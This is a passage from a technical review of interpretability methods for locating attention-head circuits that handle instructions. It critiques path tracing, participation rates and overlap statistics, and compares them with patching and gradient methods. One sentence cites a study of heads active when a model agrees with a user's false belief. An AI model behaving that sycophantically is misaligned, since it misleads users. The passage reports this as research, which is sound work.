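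The problem is worst for heads that put most of their attention on the first token. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with little to copy still has to attend somewhere. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, explain that models commonly direct this spare attention to the first token, whose value vector (the part a head copies) is close to zero. The head's output is then approximately

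$$O_t = (1-A_{t,\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde{A}_{t,j}\,v_j$$

*A* with the subscript "sink" is the attention on the first token, *v* is the value vector of each other token, and *Ã* is that token's share of the remaining attention. If a head puts 0.8 on the first token, 0.15 on the full stop and 0.05 on "hot", the full stop receives three quarters of the remaining attention. A trace at *k* = 1 still goes to the first token, so the head disappears from the full stop's paths.

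*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained without a special start token still send spare attention to whatever token comes first, only slightly less strongly. In Bigoulaeva and colleagues' prompts, the first token appears to be "Given".

Their own results depend heavily on the width. They listed the heads that took part in high-ranking paths on more than a tenth of prompts and compared the lists at different widths. For comparatives in the base model, the lists for *k* = 1 and *k* = 3 had a Jaccard similarity of 0.91 in layers 0 and 1, but only 0.22 in layers 4 and 5 and 0.19 in the last two layers. Between *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, the similarities for the same groups of layers were 1.00, 0.88 and 0.81. Heads that attend most to the first token, "Given", and second most to something useful would produce this pattern, since they would enter the trace at *k* =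 2. Whatever the cause, a list made at *k* = 1 does not reliably identify the middle- and late-layer heads that matter. Two easy improvements would be to exclude the first token and to rank links by attention multiplied by the size of the value vector.

### What the frozen maps and the cut-off leave out

The frozen maps hold only near the input they came from, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge, and Golden found that his linear system failed even for nearby inputs. The maps for the antonym prompt can still describe that one run, but they cannot predict what the model would do if someone altered the full stop's vector or removed a head, because the activation values and attention weights would change too.

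Freezing also limits what a trace can show about instructions selecting circuits. The instruction could select a circuit by changing where later heads attend or which parts of an MLP block are active, but freezing takes both as given. A trace could show that a head carried information from the full stop to "hot" in one run and not in the other, but not what made the head attend there.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) separate these influences in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They treat a head's query, key and value vectors as three inputs and estimate the effect of changing each one. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values are what it copies. Bigoulaeva and colleagues trace paths through the values alone. The ACC++ method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) goes further for the queries and keys by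 tracing what caused a head to attend to a particular token.

The cut-off at rank 100 is arbitrary, and it also ignores the size of each path's effect. If head A's matrix in the worked illustration were a hundred times smaller, its path would give "cold" a score of 0.012 and "hotter" 0.006. "Cold" would still rank first, so the path would be kept even though it would have almost no effect on the model's answer. For the same reason, the attention weights affect only which links are followed. A ranking that accounted for how much each path adds to the answer's logit would avoid this.

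### The case for not intervening

Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose not to patch the model because patching usually scores components one at a time, which can undervalue superadditive instruction vectors. In a frozen run, by contrast, the contributions of the paths add up exactly, even when two paths pass through the same MLP block.

That criticism of one-at-a-time patching is fair, but it addresses few of the objections above. The contributions add up because the frozen terms already include the interactions. If the instruction's vector in layer 4 changes which parts of layer 8's MLP block are active, that change is built into *V* for layer 8 and isn't attributed to any path.

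The top-100 rule also brings back the original problem because it scores each path alone. For example, one path might raise "cold" but raise 150 other adjectives more, while another lowers those 150 adjectives and leaves "cold" unchanged. Together they could put "cold" first, but the rule drops both because the first path ranks "cold" 151st and the second ranks it somewhere in the middle of the vocabulary.

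Superadditivity does not rule out intervening on many components at once. A researcher could remove all the high-ranking paths together and see whether the model still answers "cold", then compare the result with removing the same number of other paths with similar attention weights. Without such a test, the traces identify paths the model may depend on, but do not establish that it does.

In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) ran a test of this kind on a simpler trace. They scored each attention link by its weight multiplied by the size of the value vector, leaving out the first token. They kept the 15 strongest links into the answer position and repeated this for up to four steps back. Then they switched off all of these links. This lowered the correct token's logit by 4.42 on average in GPT-2 small on a task that requires copying a repeated pattern. Switching off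 the same number of random links lowered it by 0.09.

So following attention can find paths that affect the answer. The difference in damage between removing the traced links and removing random ones somewhat overstates this, as Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge, because the random links carried far less attention to begin with. The trace also failed on 19 of 100 prompts in GPT-2 medium, where removing its links did no more damage than removing random ones. It was unreliable when they kept only five links at each step, though that number counts links across all heads and is not comparable with Bigoulaeva and colleagues' *k*. They used models much smaller than OLMo-2 1B and two synthetic tasks, neither of which involved following an instruction.

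### How it compares with patching and gradients

The main alternatives start from interventions. ACDC, an automated version of activation patching, tests the edges of the model's graph one at a time and removes each edge that can be replaced without hurting performance. This is thorough but slow because each edge needs its own run of the model, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges.

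Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

$$(z_u^{*}-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M$$

*z_u* is *u*'s output in the original run, *z_u** is its output on a contrasting prompt, and ∇*_v M* is how sensitive the performance measure *M* is to small changes in *v*'s input. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but its linear approximation can miss interactions between components. Superadditivity is therefore a problem for EAP too.

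The estimates are rough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an R² of about 0.27 between gradient and patching scores on one task, so one explains only about a quarter of the variation in the other. EAP still recovers known circuits better than ACDC, because the ranking of the edges matters more than their exact scores. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the two prompts, which helps when the gradient at the original prompt is near zero even though the edge matters.

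EAP has one clear advantage for testing whether instructions use different heads, because it compares two prompts. If the pair is the antonym and comparative instructions, a component that has the same output in both runs scores zero. Path tracing is applied to one prompt at a time and keeps anything that favours "cold", including paths that would favour it under either instruction.

Path tracing has the advantage of keeping track of token positions. Many automated methods add up an edge's scores over the whole prompt, so a positive effect at one position can cancel a negative one at another. In GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues found that allowing this cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 4% when they used a different sample of prompts. Their position-aware version of EAP avoids the cancellation and keeps the comparison between prompts.

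It is also much faster than path tracing. *Query Circuits* (2025) timed ACDC and both forms of EAP on single prompts in GPT-2 Large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives times for attribution patching with and without a correction for curvature, which the linear estimate ignores. The models and processors differ, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Method | Model | Time per prompt |
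|---|---|---|
| Path tracing, *k* = 1 | OLMo-2 1B | about 4 minutes (6 hours for 100) |
| Path tracing, *k* = 2 | OLMo-2 1B | 1.8 hours (36 hours for 20) |
| Path tracing, *k* = 3 | OLMo-2 1B | 2.7 hours (40 hours for 15) |
| ACDC | GPT-2 Large | about 5 hours |
| EAP or EAP-IG | GPT-2 Large | under 10 seconds |
| Attribution patching | Pythia-410M | 0.8 seconds |
| Attribution patching with correction | Pythia-410M | 2.2 seconds |

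Going from one token per head (*k* = 1) to two makes path tracing about 30 times slower. This is a problem because heads that attend mainly to the first token drop out at *k* = 1. At *k* = 3, a single task took 40 hours for 15 prompts, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues could not run the SFT model at all.

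## Counting how often each head takes part

A single token can start around a thousand high-ranking paths, too many to read one by one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore reduce them to one number per head, the head participation rate. It is the "fraction of times" that a head takes part in a high-ranking path starting at the last instruction token.

These paths start at the full stop, so copying "antonym" to the full stop doesn't add to a head's count, no matter how much the model depends on that step.

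### Share of prompts or share of paths

"The fraction of times" could refer to prompts or to paths. Let *R_n* be the set of high-ranking paths from the full stop in prompt *n*, and let *N* be the number of prompts. If the fraction refers to prompts, the rate of head *h* is

$$r_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{h \text{ lies on at least one path in } R_n\}$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. If the fraction refers to paths, the rate is

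$$q_h = \frac{\sum_n \left|\{p \in R_n : h \text{ lies on } p\}\right|}{\sum_n |R_n|}$$

The two can rank heads in opposite orders. Here is an invented case with four prompts and 100 high-ranking paths in each:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Share of prompts | Share of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through head A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Paths through head B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

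Head A has the highest possible rate by prompts and almost the lowest by paths.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues almost certainly counted prompts rather than paths. The caption of their main heat map gives the values as the percentage of 100 samples in which a head is on. They also report that some heads are always on, which would be strange if they had counted paths, because every high-ranking path in every prompt would have to pass through those heads.

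Counting prompts has a drawback, because a head needs only one path out of perhaps a thousand to count as on. Suppose a head lies on 0.3% of high-ranking paths and the paths are independent. It would be on in 95% of prompts with 1,000 paths each, but in only 26% of prompts with 100 paths each. A task or token with more high-ranking paths will therefore tend to have higher rates for all its heads. Widening the trace has a similar effect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that head activity rose generally as they followed more tokens per head.

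### Estimating the rate from 100 prompts

The rates are estimates from 100 prompts per task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured their uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results to calculate a confidence interval.

For an on-or-off measurement, the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as the textbook formula for the standard error:

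$$\sqrt{\frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{N}}$$

If a head is on in half of 100 prompts, that proportion has a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.60. Drawing 10,000 resamples makes the calculation smoother but adds no new prompts. Because all 100 prompts use the same wording of the instruction, the interval reflects variation across adjectives but not across wordings.

The bootstrap fails for heads that are always on or always off in the sample. If a head was off in all 100 prompts, every resample also gives zero and the interval has no width. But a head that is on in 3% of prompts overall has about a 5% chance of being off in all 100.

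When comparing attention widths, Bigoulaeva and colleagues call a head active if its rate is above 0.1, so in a sample of 100 prompts it must be on in at least 11. For heads near this threshold, the label depends largely on which adjectives happened to be in the sample.

The number of prompts at the wider settings is also uncertain. Captions give 100 samples at every width, but the list of running times gives 20 prompts at *k* = 2 and 15 at *k* = 3. With 15 prompts, a head counts as active if it is on in just two of them. A head with a true rate of 5% would be counted as active about 1% of the time with 100 prompts, 8% with 20 and 17% with 15. If the smaller numbers are right, some of the heads that became active at wider settings may have been counted by chance.

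Bigoulaeva and colleagues also ran a t-test comparing each head's activity with Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Most heads differed significantly from the noise, and many of those that didn't were always on or always off. This is odd for a test of whether a head takes part, because an always-on head takes part in every prompt. The captions describe the p-values as measuring "head variance", and a head that never changes has none, which is probably why these heads failed the test.

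Gaussian noise is a poor baseline for binary data on whether each head is on or off. A more useful baseline would be how often each head would be on if the high-ranking paths were chosen at random from all the traced paths. A researcher could estimate this by picking the same number of traced paths at random in each prompt and recalculating the rates, then look for heads whose observed rates are higher.

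The t-test also doesn't compare two instructions. A head could differ significantly from noise under both the antonym and comparative instructions whether its rates were 0.6 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.9. Testing for a difference would require pairing the prompts by adjective and counting how often the head is on under one instruction and off under the other.

### Counting circuits and counting searches

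Li and Subramani count how often a component recurs in circuits extracted from single prompts. They score every head and MLP block on one prompt, keep a fixed percentage with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit, and repeat this for 1,000 prompts per task. A component belongs to the task's circuit if it appears in at least a share *P* of the prompt circuits:

$$S_P = \left\{c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P\right\}$$

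*C_i* is the circuit for prompt *i*, *n* is the number of prompts, and *P* is the consensus threshold. The fraction inside the braces has the same form as *r_h*, but it counts membership in a circuit instead of presence on a path.

Fixing the size of each circuit prevents the inflation that affects path counts. If every prompt's circuit contains 10% of the components, then each component appears in 10% of the circuits on average, and at most one component in five can appear in half of them or more. Path tracing has no such limit, so in principle every head could be on in every prompt.

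The threshold *P* also affects how much of a prompt's circuit the task's circuit covers. Li and Subramani scored components with EAP-IG and included 10% of them in each prompt's circuit. With *P* at 50%, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit. Mean coverage was 60.8% at a threshold of 85% and 38.5% at 100%, where a component has to appear in every prompt's circuit. For individual neurons, the median was 3.9% even at the 50% threshold.

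A high rate can also depend on the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different way of passing credit back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. These figures include MLP blocks, which made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models, so they are weak evidence about heads in those models.

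In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) count how often each head survives repeated searches, instead of counting across prompts. They ran 20 searches in the model Gemma-9B for each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, checking a sum, and checking a short word problem. Each search looks for a small set of heads that supports the task. It first switches off five neighbouring layers at a time to find the layers that matter most. It then removes all the heads in those layers, puts random groups back, and discards groups that restore too little performance. It stops when every random group of ten it tries from the remaining heads restores at least a quarter of the lost performance.

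| Study | What is repeated | What makes a head count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | 100 prompts | It lies on at least one high-ranking path | Above 10% |
| Li and Subramani | 1,000 prompts | Its score is among the highest for that prompt | 50% to 100% |
| Chowdhary and colleagues | 20 random searches | It survives the search | 50%, 75% and 95% |

A rate of 0.5 means something different in each row. In the first two rows, the head may be needed for some prompts but not others. In the last row, two searches on the same task may give different results simply because they tried different groups of heads.

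### How the threshold changes the answer

Chowdhary and colleagues found that the overlap between tasks depends on the threshold. At 50%, the heads for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20%. At 75%, they overlapped by about 9%, compared with 10% for arithmetic and word problems. At 95%, all tasks had minimal overlap. It isn't clear whether 95% means heads that survived at least 19 of the 20 searches or the top 5% of heads by survival, but either way it keeps only the most consistently selected heads.

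They conclude that tasks share many weakly involved heads while each has its own "super-heads". That may be true, but unreliable searches would produce a similar pattern. Suppose that two tasks use exactly the same heads, and that each search finds each of those heads with a probability of 0.9. At a threshold of 50%, essentially all of them would pass for both tasks, and the overlap would be close to 100%. At 95%, a head would have to turn up in at least 19 searches out of 20, which has a probability of 0.39. The expected overlap would be

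$$\frac{0.39^2}{2(0.39)-0.39^2} \approx 0.24$$

So the overlap would fall from about 100% to 24% without any difference between the tasks.

The searches were probably noisy. Chowdhary and colleagues measure performance by how accurately a simple classifier can tell correct examples from incorrect ones using the model's final vectors. For word problems, accuracy was 77% in the full model and 56% without the most important layers, so restoring a quarter of the loss means reaching about 61%. They used batches of 50 examples. In a batch that size, chance typically moves an accuracy of 61% by about seven points, which is more than the five-point gain the searches were meant to detect.

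They acknowledge that different searches found somewhat different heads, and suggest that a task may have several equivalent circuits. A good check would be to split the 20 searches for one task into two groups of ten and measure the overlap between the heads each group finds. If two groups of grammar searches overlapped by only 30% at the strictest threshold, the low overlap between grammar and arithmetic would be much less informative.

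A stricter cut-off doesn't always reduce overlap. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares the connections used by base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For the ten highest-ranked connections, the Jaccard similarity was 0.67 in both the Llama and Qwen pairs. For the top 1,000, it was 0.47 in the Llama pair and 0.35 in the Qwen pair. Because the same pair's overlap can look high or low depending on the cut-off, the paper argues for fixing the cut-off in advance.

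Ties cause a further problem. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two versions of a small transformer trained on proofs, one with most of its weights held at zero. The two versions' top ten heads had an overlap of 0.666 when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but only about 0.028 with random tie-breaking, so most of the apparent agreement came from the rule. Participation rates are prone to the same problem because every always-on head has a rate of exactly 1, so a top-ten list could simply reflect the order in which the software numbers the heads.

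### Different circuits with the same rates

Even exact rates don't show how the heads are connected. Suppose a model has two early heads, A and B, and two later ones, C and D. On every antonym prompt, C uses A's output and D uses B's. On every comparative prompt, C uses B's output and D uses A's. All four heads have a rate of 1 under both instructions, so the profiles are identical even though the circuits share no connections between heads.

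A real example comes close to this. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted a circuit from GPT-2 for identifying the recipient in a sentence, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit on its own picked the right name every time. They shared 64.2% of their components but only 96 of 2,351 connections, or 4.1%. This shows that two lists of components can look fairly similar while the connections between them are almost entirely different. It does not show that the model normally switches between two circuits, because the penalty was designed to produce this difference.

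An average can also obscure the fact that different prompts use different circuits. Most short adjectives form the comparative with "-er", as in "hotter", while many longer ones use "more", as in "more beautiful". If 30% of the adjectives in a sample took "more", a head with a rate of 0.3 might take part in exactly the prompts with those adjectives, or in a random 30% of all prompts. The rate would be the same in both cases, but the head would belong to a separate mechanism for "more" only in the first.

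Such mixtures do occur. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had average similarities of only 0.30 to 0.66 when compared by their top 5% of connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a cleaner split in GPT-2 small, again on the recipient task, where circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, which followed the wording of the sentence.

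Recording how often each pair of heads is on together would reveal some of these mixtures with little extra work. If two heads each have a rate of 0.5, their joint rate could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A joint rate of 0 would suggest two alternative circuits, and 0.5 would suggest a single circuit that the model uses on half the prompts. If the heads were independent, the joint rate would be about 0.25.

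Rates also leave out the direction of a head's effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied heads that researchers had selected by the size of their effect on tasks given through examples. In Pythia models, these heads divided into "writers", which push towards the correct answer, and "cancellers", which push against it. Ranking heads by effect size mixes the two kinds. Path tracing partly avoids this by keeping only paths that favour the correct answer, but it tests individual paths, not whole heads. A head that lies on one weak path favouring "cold" and ten strong paths opposing it would still count as on.

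The rates also don't measure what information a head carries. In GPT-2 small, the head that moves the recipient's name to the output takes part in both groups of circuits and would have the same rate in both, even though it receives markedly different signals in each.

### When a rate describes a mechanism

A participation rate is a fair summary of a mechanism if most prompts use the same connections between the same heads, and if tests show that the frequently used heads matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes close to meeting these conditions for a copying task. The paper extracts a circuit for each of five groups of inputs and counts how many of the five circuits contain each connection, which retains information that a count of heads would lose. Keeping only the connections found in at least three circuits preserved 95% or more of the full circuit's accuracy in most cases, so the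 frequently used connections are nearly enough for the task.

Frequency alone is weak evidence that a head matters for a particular task. Li and Subramani's circuits for Boolean logic recurred consistently across prompts, yet removing them did little more damage than removing random components. One of the few heads that appeared in their circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B directs most of its attention to the first token and isn't specific to any of the tasks.

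No one has run a comparable test on Bigoulaeva and colleagues' rates, which measure how consistently the traced paths pass through each head across adjectives. If a head's rate differs between antonyms and comparatives by more than sampling error, the traced paths differ between the two instructions, though this could simply be because one instruction has more high-ranking paths. The two instructions may use different circuits even if the rates match.

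## Comparing the head profiles of two instructions

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used participation rates to test whether different instructions use different circuits. For antonyms, comparatives and animal colours, they found nearly the same heads active in layers 0 to 3 and different ones after that. They take this as evidence that the instruction vector acts as a circuit selector. In their account, early layers build every instruction vector with "nearly identical, instruction-agnostic circuits", and later layers use a circuit that depends on the vector.

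Participation rates can show whether two instructions share their early heads and differ in their later ones. Nobody changed the instruction vector to check whether the later heads changed with it, so the rates don't establish that the vector causes the later difference.

### The scores for antonyms and comparatives

Much of the evidence consists of heat maps of head activity. The only numbers comparing two instructions are in the appendix and cover one pair, antonyms and comparatives. The similarity tables in the main text compare different attention widths for the same instruction. They are easy to mistake for a comparison between instructions because they also show high overlap in early layers and lower overlap later.

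The table below gives the Jaccard similarity between the heads active for antonyms and those active for comparatives, on paths that start at the last instruction token. A head presumably counts as active if its rate is above 0.1, as in the comparison of widths. There are no SFT scores at *k* = 3.

| Width | Model | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | Base | 0.762 | 0.500 | 0.714 |
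| *k* = 1 | SFT | 0.952 | 0.333 | 0.727 |
| *k* = 1 | DPO | 0.909 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| *k* = 2 | Base | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.577 |
| *k* = 2 | SFT | 0.933 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| *k* = 2 | DPO | 0.935 | 0.700 | 0.826 |
| *k* = 3 | Base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.806 |
| *k* = 3 | DPO | 0.969 | 0.679 | 0.769 |

Layers 0 to 2 score at least as high as every later group of layers in every row, so the claim about early layers holds for this pair. Whether the claim about later layers holds depends on the width. At *k* = 1, the two instructions share half or fewer of the active heads in layers 6 to 9. At *k* = 3, the base model uses the same heads in those layers for both instructions, and most of the other later scores at the wider settings are between about 0.7 and 0.9. The wider traces are more complete, because *k* = 1 misses any head that attends mainly to the first token.

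The overlap also does not fall steadily with depth. In six of the eight rows, it is higher in layers 10 to 15 than in layers 6 to 9. The table omits layers 3 to 5, where the heat maps are supposed to show the instructions beginning to diverge.

All these scores come from versions of one 1-billion-parameter model, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may show more elaborate patterns. The scores at the wider settings may also be based on only 20 or 15 prompts.

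### How much overlap to expect by chance

Bigoulaeva and colleagues note that similarity rises with *k* because more heads become active. Some of that rise would happen even if the heads were picked at random. They don't report how much similarity to expect by chance, but a rough estimate is easy to calculate.

Suppose a group of layers has *N* heads and each instruction activates a share *p* of them at random. On average, *p*²*N* heads are active under both instructions and (2*p* − *p*²)*N* under at least one, so the expected similarity is about

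$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

| Share of heads active | Expected similarity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

A similarity of 0.5 would be well above chance if each instruction activated a fifth of the heads, but below chance if each activated four fifths.

The paper doesn't report how many heads were active, but some of the counts can be inferred from the scores because each score is a ratio of two whole numbers. Layers 0 to 2 have 48 heads, and the only fraction with a denominator of 48 or less that rounds to 0.969, the DPO score at *k* = 3, is 31/32. So 32 heads were active under at least one instruction, and 31 of them were active under both. With about two thirds of the heads active, chance would give a similarity of about 0.49, so the overlap in early layers is much higher than chance.

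The lowest score in the table, 0.286, is 2/7 or an equivalent fraction such as 4/14. If it is 2/7, only seven heads in layers 6 to 9 were active under at least one instruction, and two of those were active under both. If one of the other five had also been active under both, the score would be 3/7, or 0.43. If one of the two shared heads had fallen below the threshold for one instruction, the score would be 1/7, or 0.14.

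Numbers this small are plausible. Every path that the method traces at *k* = 1 is also traced at *k* = 3, so on the same prompts the heads active at *k* = 1 are a subset of those active at *k* = 3. The similarity between the two widths is then just the smaller count divided by the larger. For the DPO model in layers 4 and 5, it was 0.20 for comparatives and 0.18 for antonyms. Those layers have 32 heads between them, so no more than six heads can have been active at *k* = 1 for comparatives and no more than five for antonyms. (This is approximate if the wider traces used fewer prompts.)

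If layers 6 to 9 were about as sparse, the similarity expected by chance would be roughly 0.1. Even the lowest score in the table would then be above chance, so it would be odd to treat it as evidence for separate circuits. The two instructions would differ in most of their middle-layer heads but still share more of them than expected from random selection.

A low score can also arise when all of one instruction's active heads are also active for the other. If antonyms activated seven heads and comparatives activated two of the same seven, the similarity would again be 2/7. The antonym instruction might activate more heads because it has more high-ranking paths. Reporting how many heads were active only for antonyms, only for comparatives and for both would show whether this happened.

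High similarity scores also need careful interpretation. In the Gemma 2 models, Li and Subramani found that the circuits for any two tasks had a similarity of at least 0.62, and in one case the circuits for Boolean logic and for identifying the recipient in a sentence were identical. But those circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, so their similarity shows very little about attention heads.

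Random selection is also too low a baseline for overlap, because some heads are active in almost any task. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the heads involved when a model agrees with a user's false belief with those involved when it judges a false statement. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the top 15 for each task had 13 in common, where chance predicts about one. As a stricter baseline, the paper repeats the comparison with unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic. These still overlapped by four to seven times the chance level, so any two tasks may share that much.

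Pandey also used a permutation test that shuffles heads only within their own layer, so that overlap expected just from two tasks using the same layers is not counted as evidence that they share heads. Ecologists face much the same problem when they ask whether two species occur in the same places, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* describes tests of the Jaccard index against a model in which the two species occur independently.

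### Other explanations for the pattern

Some of the overlap in early layers comes from the prompts' shared format. Both adjective instructions end in a full stop at the same position, and the same adjective follows. In layer 0, a head's raw attention score for two tokens depends only on those tokens and the distance between them. The raw score from "hot" to the full stop is therefore the same under both instructions, and only the scores of other words, such as "antonym" or "comparative", can change which token receives the most attention. Any two instructions of equal length that end in a full stop would probably share many of their layer-0 heads.

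This can't be the whole explanation, because the first token of the query is also identical under both instructions but has lower scores. For paths that start there, the similarity in layers 0 to 2 at *k* = 1 is 0.250 in the base model, 0.714 in the SFT model and 0.625 in the DPO model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take the higher scores at the full stop as a sign that the model performs a particular kind of computation there. The scores could also be higher because more early heads attend to full stops, which would raise the overlap by itself.

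They also say that similarity is not this high before the full stop. This is true at *k* = 1, where the preceding token scores 0.375 or less in layers 0 to 2. The low score is unsurprising, because this token is the end of "antonym" in one instruction and "form" in the other. At *k* = 3 the statement is wrong for the base model, where the preceding token scores 0.931 in layers 0 to 2 and 1.000 in layers 6 to 9.

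The late-layer scores have a different problem, which is that they hardly depend on where the paths start. In the base model, the similarity in layers 10 to 15 at *k* = 1 is 0.714 for paths from the full stop, from the token before it and from the token after it. At *k* = 2 it is 0.577 for all three. Most paths have probably merged by these layers and pass through the same heads. The scores may well reflect a real difference between the two prompts, but they don't link that difference to the instruction vector at the full stop.

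The tracing method could show a difference between two runs that use the same heads in the same way. It keeps a path if the correct answer ranks in the top 100, and the correct answer is "cold" in the antonym run and "hotter" in the comparative run. Suppose a late head contributes the same vector in both runs, and this vector favours "hotter" but not "cold". The head would count as active for comparatives and inactive for antonyms. Scoring both answers in both runs would detect this. If the head's paths also favour "hotter" in the antonym run, the instruction has not selected that head.

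The animal tasks add little because Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced them only at *k* = 1 and compared them only by eye. They found that head activity at the first full stop of the flying instruction resembles activity at the colour instruction's full stop, but activity at the end of the flying instruction differs markedly from both. They take this, too, as evidence that models represent instructions eagerly.

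The colour and flying instructions are different tasks. If their profiles look alike at comparable full stops, but profiles from two positions within the flying instruction look different, the profile may depend more on the starting token than on the task. The flying instruction probably ends in a different token from the others. Its last token is at position 19, which is consistent with a tokenizer that joins the closing quotation mark and the full stop into one token.

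### Two wordings and two halves of the sample

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the lists of heads would be for two wordings of the same instruction. If the DPO model's heads for "state its antonym" and "give the word with the opposite meaning" also had a similarity of 0.3 in layers 6 to 9, the score of 0.286 between antonyms and comparatives would be no evidence of a difference between tasks. If the two wordings scored 0.9, the 0.286 would be strong evidence of one. Tracing the 200 rewordings of each instruction would provide this baseline.

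Sampling noise alone can produce a low similarity score. For example, a hypothetical instruction might have two heads that are always on and six that are each on in exactly 10% of prompts. In a sample of 100 prompts, each of the six has about a 42% chance of passing the threshold. Two separate samples for this instruction would share about three of the roughly six heads that are active in at least one sample. Their similarity would be about 0.5, the same as the base model's score in layers 6 to 9 at *k* = 1.

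The simplest check is to split the sample. A researcher could list the antonym heads from 50 adjectives, then compare that list with the antonym heads and the comparative heads from the other 50. If the instruction matters, the two antonym lists should be more alike than the antonym and comparative lists. Because each adjective appears under both instructions, the researcher could also swap the labels "antonym" and "comparative" for a random half of the adjectives, recalculate the similarity between the two instructions' heads, and repeat this many times. If the instructions really differ, the similarity under the original labels should be lower than in nearly all of the shuffled versions.

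Pandey reports that in Qwen2.5-32B, head scores from two halves of the data correlated at 0.87, while the rank correlation between his two tasks was 0.85. If the two coefficients are comparable, changing the task altered the scores only slightly more than changing the sample did.

Other studies suggest that the baseline similarity for a single task can be low. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used EAP-IG to extract circuits from 100 random resamples of the same data. The average similarity between two such circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the attention components of circuits from the same group of inputs were only 0.014 to 0.042 more similar than those of circuits from different groups.

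The evidence on rewording is mixed. Méloux and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, so rewording seems to change the circuits less than resampling does. However, they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks, so the averages for rewording and resampling cover different sets of tasks.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much larger effect. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to a singular or plural noun. The prompts followed several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They saw the same dependence on templates in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks.

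If instructions behaved this way, two wordings of the antonym instruction could differ as much as antonyms and comparatives do. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues varied the structure of whole sentences, a bigger change than replacing "antonym" with "opposite". They also compared connections, which can differ almost completely between circuits that share most of their components. And Davidson and colleagues found nearly the same top heads for short and long instructions. But the effect on the heads in the table still needs to be measured.

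Wu and colleagues also show why a comparison needs more than one baseline. They tested models that had fewer nonzero weights after training, to see whether these models would use one circuit for every template. As the number of weights fell, the overlap between templates rose, but so did the overlap between different tasks, which reached about the level of the overlap between templates within one of the tasks. The models may simply have been using a smaller set of components for more purposes. Similarly, the higher scores at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3 could mean that the two instructions share a mechanism, or only that wider traces activate more heads for any instruction.

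### Whether post-training adds circuit selection

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim in their introduction that a base model can already build the instruction vectors, but that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for enabling those vectors to select circuits. If so, the model should use much the same later heads for the two adjective instructions before post-training and different heads for each afterward.

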